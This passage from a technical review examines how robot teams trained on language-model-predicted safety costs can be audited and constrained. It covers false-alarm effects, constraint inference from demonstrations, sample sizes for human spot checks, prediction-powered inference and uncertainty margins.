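Random false alarms add to the predicted cost however the robots behave. If each one adds 0.7, the 20 false alarms in an episode with two robots add 14, again ignoring discounting. Two robots that never broke the rule would still exceed a budget of 10, so λ would keep rising and the reward would matter less and less. With four robots, false alarms would add 28. The user could raise the budget as the team grows, but if the judge then made fewer false alarms than expected, the robots could commit real violations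 without exceeding the budget.

The errors would probably come in clusters, because a robot's description changes little from one step to the next. A robot parked beside a harmless object that the judge mistakes for a hazard could cause 500 false alarms in one episode and none in the next 24, which also averages 20 per episode. Clustering also limits the benefit of having two robots report the same collision. If the judge missed a collision in 10% of descriptions and its errors were independent, it would miss both reports only 1% of the time. But two robots that meet head-on have almost identical descriptions, so the judge will probably get both right or both wrong.

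### The test with four robots

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues increased the number of Ants in the robot task from two to four, kept the rules against blue hazards and collisions, and compared SMALL with plain MAPPO and HAPPO. They report that, as with two robots, SMALL earned slightly lower rewards than the other methods but had far fewer violations.

Four robots are much harder to keep apart than two. On a floor four metres by four, two robots placed at random are less than a metre apart about 16% of the time. Four robots form six pairs, so on average 0.94 pairs would be too close at any moment. The preprint's main text suggests that the violation count didn't include collisions, so the results may not fully reflect this difficulty.

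The baselines' costs also fell during training, especially HAPPO's, although these algorithms never receive a cost. Wang and colleagues report this for the Easy and Medium layouts in their text, but the graph's caption refers to Easy and Hard. They suggest that the rule's embedding in the baselines' input may have helped the robots understand the constraint.

This seems unlikely without a cost signal from which to learn what the embedding means. A simpler explanation is that four Ants on a small floor get in each other's way, so they learn to keep apart from reward alone. That would lower the cost only if the cost included collisions. The robots may also have learned more direct routes that happened to cross fewer hazards. Training HAPPO without the embedding would show whether the embedding is responsible for the lower costs.

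The test is reasonable evidence that SMALL still works when a team doubles in size. But both rules concern a robot's immediate surroundings, so the test doesn't show how SMALL would handle a rule like the one about the corridor. The 2026 edition omits it, though its highway task has five learning cars.

### Learning shared rules from several demonstrators

Researchers have also inferred constraints by watching several experts interact. This is still unusual. Of the 18 methods tabulated in the survey by Liu and colleagues, 14 handle only a single agent.

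In *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems*, Liu and Zhu (2022) had several learners infer both the rewards and the constraints of a group of cooperating experts. Each learner sees only some of the demonstrations and keeps them private, but the learners exchange their estimates until they agree. Each expert's cost depends on the states and actions of all the experts, so it can represent the corridor rule, which SMALL's cost can't do for a robot that can't see its partner.

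However, the learners build this cost as a weighted sum of features that people choose in advance. They could learn the corridor rule only if those features included one such as "two robots are in the corridor".

In the first experiment, three experts crossed a 9-by-9 grid while avoiding obstacles and each other. Four learners received 10, 20, 30 and 40 demonstrations. They inferred no false constraints but missed 18% of the real ones, mostly bans on actions the experts would rarely have taken anyway. Policies based on the inferred constraints broke a constraint in 1–2% of cases. In the second experiment, people steered simulated drones, and two learners shared nine pairs of flights. The learners missed no constraints, and the drones reached their doors without a collision 97% of the time.

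The constraints to be learned in the grid were obstacles, which a single expert could have revealed. The experiments therefore show that the method can learn from interacting experts, but they don't test whether it can learn a joint rule. The number of joint state-action combinations also grows quickly with the number of experts. Each expert can be in any of 81 cells and has nine actions, so three experts have 81³ × 9³, or about 387 million, combinations, and four would have about 282 billion.

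Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, address joint rules directly. They assume that the demonstrators are in a local Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them could do better by slightly changing its own path while the others keep to theirs. They also assume that each robot's objective J is known, for example a preference for short, smooth paths. Suppose two robots must stay at least an unknown distance θ apart. The constraint is then

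g = θ² − (distance between the robots)² ≤ 0,

and, leaving out the terms for the robot's motion and its start and finish, an equilibrium path satisfies

∇J + μ∇g = 0, μ ≥ 0, μ × g = 0.

Here μ measures how strongly the constraint pushes the robot off its preferred path. If the robot swerves, ∇J isn't zero, so μ must be positive. The last condition then requires g to be zero, so the distance at that moment is exactly θ, and we can infer the rule from the swerve.

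In an early version of the work, Zhang and colleagues tested this with three simulated robots that had to keep minimum distances of 4, 5 and 6 from the others. From one demonstration, the method recovered the limits of 5 and 6 but not the limit of 4. When two robots meet, the larger limit determines how close they get, so the robot with the limit of 4 never came close enough to another robot to reveal it.

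To handle such gaps cautiously, the method treats a plan as safe only if it satisfies the rule for every value of θ that fits the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a plan also satisfies the true rule if their assumptions hold. They tested the method in simulation and on real robots, with rules about avoiding collisions, staying close and keeping another robot in view. When they applied a single-agent method to the same kind of data, it failed to recover the constraints accurately.

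This approach can handle joint rules, but someone has to supply the form of the rule, and the method then infers the numbers in it from demonstrations. For the corridor, an engineer would write that two robots may not both be between points p and q, and the method would look for p and q. It would need demonstrations in which one robot waits outside even though going in would better serve its objective.

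For single agents, *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) removes the need to know the constraint's form by training a neural network to represent it. The method needs only safe demonstrations and a learned model of how the robot moves. It uses the model to generate small variations on each demonstration that would have earned more reward, and treats these as probable violations because the expert passed them up. A team with a common reward could perhaps use the same method by treating all its robots as one agent with a very long state. The network could then represent the corridor rule, but the paper doesn't test the method on teams.

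## Checking safety with a small amount of ground truth

A company that trains its robots on predicted costs can still have somebody check a sample of their behaviour against the rule. In the office with the three delivery robots, a person can do this without a programmed counter by watching short clips from the past month and deciding whether the robot in each clip was on a wet floor. The company then compares these answers with the predictor's log.

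Missed violations can be found only by checking steps that the predictor didn't flag. Checking only the flagged steps is less work, because there are few of them, but it shows only how many flags were false alarms. In the doormat example, the trained robots crossed 20 wet doormats a day and the log contained no flags, so somebody who checked only flagged steps would have had no steps to check.

The clips also have to show the final robots, because in the same example the predictor missed one crossing in 50 before training and all of them afterwards. A new building, a new judging model or another round of training can change the errors, so each requires new clips.

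### How many clean checks it takes

Call one robot at one time step an agent-step, and let p be the share of unflagged agent-steps that contain a violation. This miss rate is a share of steps, whereas recall is a share of violations. If a company draws n unflagged agent-steps independently and at random, the chance that none contains a violation is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

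p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

So 300 clean checks put the miss rate below about 1%. In an episode with two robots and 1,000 time steps, there are 2,000 agent-steps, so a 1% miss rate would mean 20 missed violations. HAPPO's two Ants, which trained without any cost signal, committed 22.4 violations per episode. If each violation took up one agent-step, 300 clean checks would barely distinguish a safe team from one that ignores the rule.

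| Clean checks | Upper bound on the miss rate | Missed violations it still allows per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

At ten seconds per clip, 300 checks take 50 minutes and 6,000 take almost 17 hours. When each robot is checked separately, larger teams need more checks. Ten robots produce 10,000 agent-steps per episode, so it takes about 30,000 clean checks to show that fewer than one violation per episode is being missed. For a rule like "At most one robot in the corridor", the reviewer has to look at the whole team at one moment. An episode has only 1,000 such moments, so about 3,000 clean checks are enough for any number of robots, though each check takes longer.

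If one of 300 clips shows a violation, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, or 31 missed violations per episode. The company would probably add wet doormats to the descriptor, retrain the robots and draw 300 new clips. This is sensible, but a clean audit is weaker evidence if the company repeats the process until it gets one. A team with a miss rate of 1% passes a single audit of 300 clips about 5% of the time. If ten successive versions all had that miss rate, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%.

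SMALL's similarity score could help the company choose clips, because an unflagged step is more likely to be a missed violation if its description closely resembles the rule. The company could check such steps more often and give each one less weight in the total. It would still need clips from the rest of the log, because a violation may score low if, for example, the rule is about wet floors and the description mentions only a doormat.

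### Why steps from one episode count for less

The arithmetic assumes independent draws, but steps within an episode are correlated. A robot on a wet floor at step 400 is probably still there at step 401, and if the floor stays dry for a whole episode, all of that episode's steps are clean for the same reason.

The company could collect 6,000 checks by watching three complete episodes of two robots. If all three were clean, it would know that those episodes had no missed violations, but it would know little about other episodes. Up to 63% of all episodes could still contain a missed violation, because the chance of seeing three clean episodes would then be (1 − 0.63)³, or about 0.05. Taking one check from each of 6,000 different episodes would support the bound in the table.

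Between these extremes, a standard approximation is

effective number of checks = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of checks per episode and ρ is the correlation between two steps of the same episode. Suppose the 300 clips come from ten episodes, 30 from each, and ρ is 0.2. They are then worth about 44 independent checks. The upper bound is about 7%, which allows 136 missed violations per episode.

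The company cannot estimate ρ from a clean sample, because every answer is the same. It can avoid the problem by taking one step from each of 300 episodes or by drawing steps at random from the whole month's log. The bound then holds for that month however the violations cluster, because the draws are independent. It holds for the following month only if the robots, the floors and the cleaning schedule stay much the same.

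### Combining many predictions with few checks

The predictor has already scored every step in the log, and a statistical method can make use of those scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of correct labels with a large set of predictions. Their confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about the model behind the predictions, and more accurate predictions make them narrower. For an average, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) writes the estimate as

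(1/N) Σ f(X̃_i) + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f(X_i)).

The first term is the average predicted cost over all N logged steps. The second corrects this average using the n steps that somebody checked, where Y is the true cost and f is the predicted cost. With yes-or-no costs, the correction is the share of checked steps that were missed violations minus the share that were false alarms. The checked steps must be a random sample of all steps, whether flagged or not.

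Suppose the predictor flags 0.20% of a million agent-steps as violations, and 10,000 random checks find 12 missed violations and 5 false alarms. The difference of 7 in 10,000 raises the estimated violation rate to 0.27%, or 5.4 violations per episode of 2,000 agent-steps. The 95% interval is about ±0.08 percentage points. The checks alone would give an interval of about ±0.10, and it would take about 16,000 of them to match the narrower one.

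The saving depends on how many errors the predictor makes per real violation. For every 100 real violations, Lou and colleagues' predictor missed 2 and raised about 11 false alarms, so a company would need only about an eighth as many checks as without it. But if a judge caught all 6 violations in an episode and raised 20 false alarms, the correction would be noisier than the violation count itself, and the method would need more than three times as many checks as ignoring the judge.

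*PPI++* (2023) avoids this loss by automatically setting the weight on the predictions between 0 and 1. In the example with 20 false alarms, the best weight is about 0.23, which saves a little under a quarter of the checks.

The method no longer saves any checks once training has taught the robots to avoid everything the predictor flags, which is when a company needs it most. At that point, f is zero at every step, so the formula reduces to the average of Y over the checked steps. This estimate is still correct, but it is ordinary sampling and makes no use of the predictor.

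The usual confidence interval can also mislead when errors are very rare. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on confidence intervals for policies, describes the estimate as asymptotically normal, which means that the interval is reliable for large samples. But if the reviewer and the predictor agree in all 300 checks, the correction and its estimated spread are both zero. The interval then reflects only the variation in the predictions, and the predictor appears to miss almost nothing. The earlier calculation, which allows for 20 missed violations per episode, is the better one to use in this case.

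*Valid Survey Simulations* lists two further conditions. First, the labelled and unlabelled data must be independent draws from the same source. This rules out checking a few episodes step by step, or checking the untrained robots and applying the correction to the trained ones. Second, the predictor must be independent of the labels. If the company uses its 300 answers to rewrite the judge's prompt, it can't use the same answers to estimate how often the new prompt fails.

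Zrnic and Candès (2023) relax the last condition in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* by using the same small set of labels to train a predictor and correct its bias. They find that this gives more precise results than setting some of the labels aside for training. The method would help a company that wants a better estimate for one fixed team of robots. But if the company then trains the robots on the improved predictor, the labels describe behaviour the retrained robots may no longer show.

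### Adding a margin for uncertainty

An audit finds missed violations after the robots have committed them. Several methods are meant to allow for errors in the cost during training, but researchers tested the three described here only with a single agent.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present SOOPER, a method for robots that keep learning while in use. When the cost is unknown, SOOPER learns a model of it and replaces the prediction with

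predicted cost + β × uncertainty,

where β sets the degree of caution. In practice, the uncertainty is the spread among several neural networks trained on the same task. If their average prediction is 0.1, the spread is 0.15 and β is 2, the robot treats the cost as 0.4. A further margin covers uncertainty about how the robot will move.

SOOPER also checks each action before the robot takes it. It adds the cost so far to a cautious forecast of the further cost if a fallback policy took over after that action. If the budget is 5, the cost so far is 3.2 and the forecast is 1.5, the total is 4.7 and the action goes ahead. With a forecast of 2, the total would be 5.2, so the fallback policy would take over at once.

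Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, a certain kind of noise, a fallback policy that is already safe, and a calibrated model, meaning one whose stated margin contains the truth for every state and action. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, their method, SOOPER, roughly doubled the reward of the fallback policy and stayed within the budget throughout learning in all five repetitions.

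Calibration is the difficult condition for a predictor like SMALL's to meet. If a company used the disagreement among five judging models as the uncertainty, all five would probably predict zero cost for a wet doormat, so the spread would be zero and no value of β would add a margin. SOOPER's networks learn from costs that the environment supplies, and its tally requires those costs during the run. If predicted costs replaced them, the tally would also omit any violation the predictor missed.

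Several robots would also need a joint fallback. Stopping seems safe for one robot, but if two robots stop in a corridor that only one may use, they keep breaking the rule until somebody moves them.

### Carrying the prediction error into the guarantee

Another approach is to state how wrong the predicted cost may be and calculate how that error affects safety. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) does this for a policy that learns from recorded runs. Its method, B2R, discards the runs that went over budget, relabels the rest as having used exactly the full budget, and trains a network to imitate them.

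Let e be the largest average error per step in the predicted cost, H the number of steps, d the budget and m a safety margin. Su and colleagues assume that e × H is less than m and that the planned cost is at most d − m/2. Their theorem then states

expected cost ≤ d − (m − e × H).

However, the assumption puts the planned cost only m/2 below d, so adding the errors gives the weaker bound d − m/2 + e × H.

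Under the weaker bound, with a budget of 10 and an episode of 1,000 time steps, the average error must be below 0.01 per time step, even if the planned cost is zero. A judge that is wrong about 1% of agent-steps makes 20 errors in an episode with two robots, or 0.02 per time step, which is twice the limit.

The theorem also bounds the chance that a single run stays within the budget:

probability ≥ 1 − exp( −(m − e × H)² / (2 × H × C²) ),

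where C is the highest possible cost of one step. If m − e × H is 10, H is 1,000 and C is 1, the guaranteed probability is only about 5%. Raising it to 95% would take a value of about 77. For long episodes with small budgets, the formula therefore promises very little, although real runs may be much safer than it implies.

B2R did better in tests than we would expect from these numbers, staying within the cost limits in 35 of 38 tasks. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about prediction errors can fail when the agent reaches situations far from its training data. A policy trained on predicted costs may move toward those situations if missed violations increase its reward. Auditing the final robots could provide an estimate of e, but 300 random checks with no errors would only show that e is below about 0.01 for each robot.

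### A cost function that is strict on purpose

In work by Xue and colleagues from May 2026, a language model writes cost functions that include a safety margin in their code. Each function must flag all of the known violations (up to 100) and between 10% and 30% of the safe examples.

In one task, a robot had to stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The model's first function used 0.3 metres for hazards and flagged 2% of the safe examples, which was too few. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%. After another round of feedback, the final function used 0.45 metres for hazards and 0.6 for pillars.

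Being strict also limits simulation error. Xue and colleagues use a learned simulator to find states that are still safe but from which a violation has become unavoidable, such as a robot moving too fast to stop. The simulator's errors add up with every step, and a wider danger zone leaves fewer steps to simulate between such a state and the first flagged one.

The researchers added their method to three existing algorithms and tested them on 17 single-robot tasks. The best version met the safety standard in 15 tasks, whereas the same algorithm without the method met it in none. However, the method reduced that algorithm's average reward from 0.50 to 0.14 on the paper's scale, so much of the gain in safety came from sacrificing task performance. Safety was poor when the researchers left out either the instruction to be strict or the check against examples.

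The method's main guarantee for detecting states where a violation has become unavoidable assumes that the violation follows within a fixed number of steps and that the simulator's error is bounded. Another theorem doesn't require bounded error, but it shows only that adding the method doesn't make the algorithm underestimate danger more than before. Neither result covers hazards that the cost function leaves out.

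Known violations are a much more efficient test than random clips, because each one tests recall directly. If a function catches 100 out of 100, the 95% upper bound on the share it misses is about 3%. This bound holds only if the 100 are a random sample of the violations that the trained robots would commit, and if nobody used them to improve the function. Xue and colleagues' feedback loop does use them, so a perfect score partly reflects fitting. A company would need a separate set to measure recall, and if neither set included a wet doormat, the function could pass both tests and still miss every wet doormat.

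### Shields for some rules, predicted costs for others

Wang and colleagues suggest combining SMALL's costs with shields or barrier functions, which correct unsafe actions while the robots run. They call this "a promising next step" but haven't tested it. They also note that such safeguards depend on prior knowledge or manually specified conditions, which SMALL was meant to avoid.

Once an engineer has written the barrier function h for collisions, a programmed cost takes only one more line of code, which returns 1 when h is negative (the robots are too close) and 0 otherwise. That line gives the company a true cost for training and an automatic count of violations, so it has little reason to also use a predicted cost for that rule.

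A formal condition is worth writing for collisions because they can do serious harm, the rule against them rarely changes, and the robots can measure distance. The company would still use predicted costs for the rules about wet floors and messes by the lift, which change daily and involve nothing the robots measure. Reviewers could then spend their hours on these rules, since the program already counts the collisions.

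A shield that queried the language model before each action would need no formal condition, but it would let through any unsafe action the model missed. It would also be slow. Two robots with five possible actions each have 25 joint actions, so checking them all would take at least 25 queries per time step, plus a forecast of where each joint action leads.

The two kinds of protection can also conflict. If two robots meet beside a wet patch, the smallest correction that prevents a collision may push one of them onto the patch. Most people would accept that, but the correction adds a violation that the policy alone might not have committed. The company therefore has to take its clips from robots running with the shield on.
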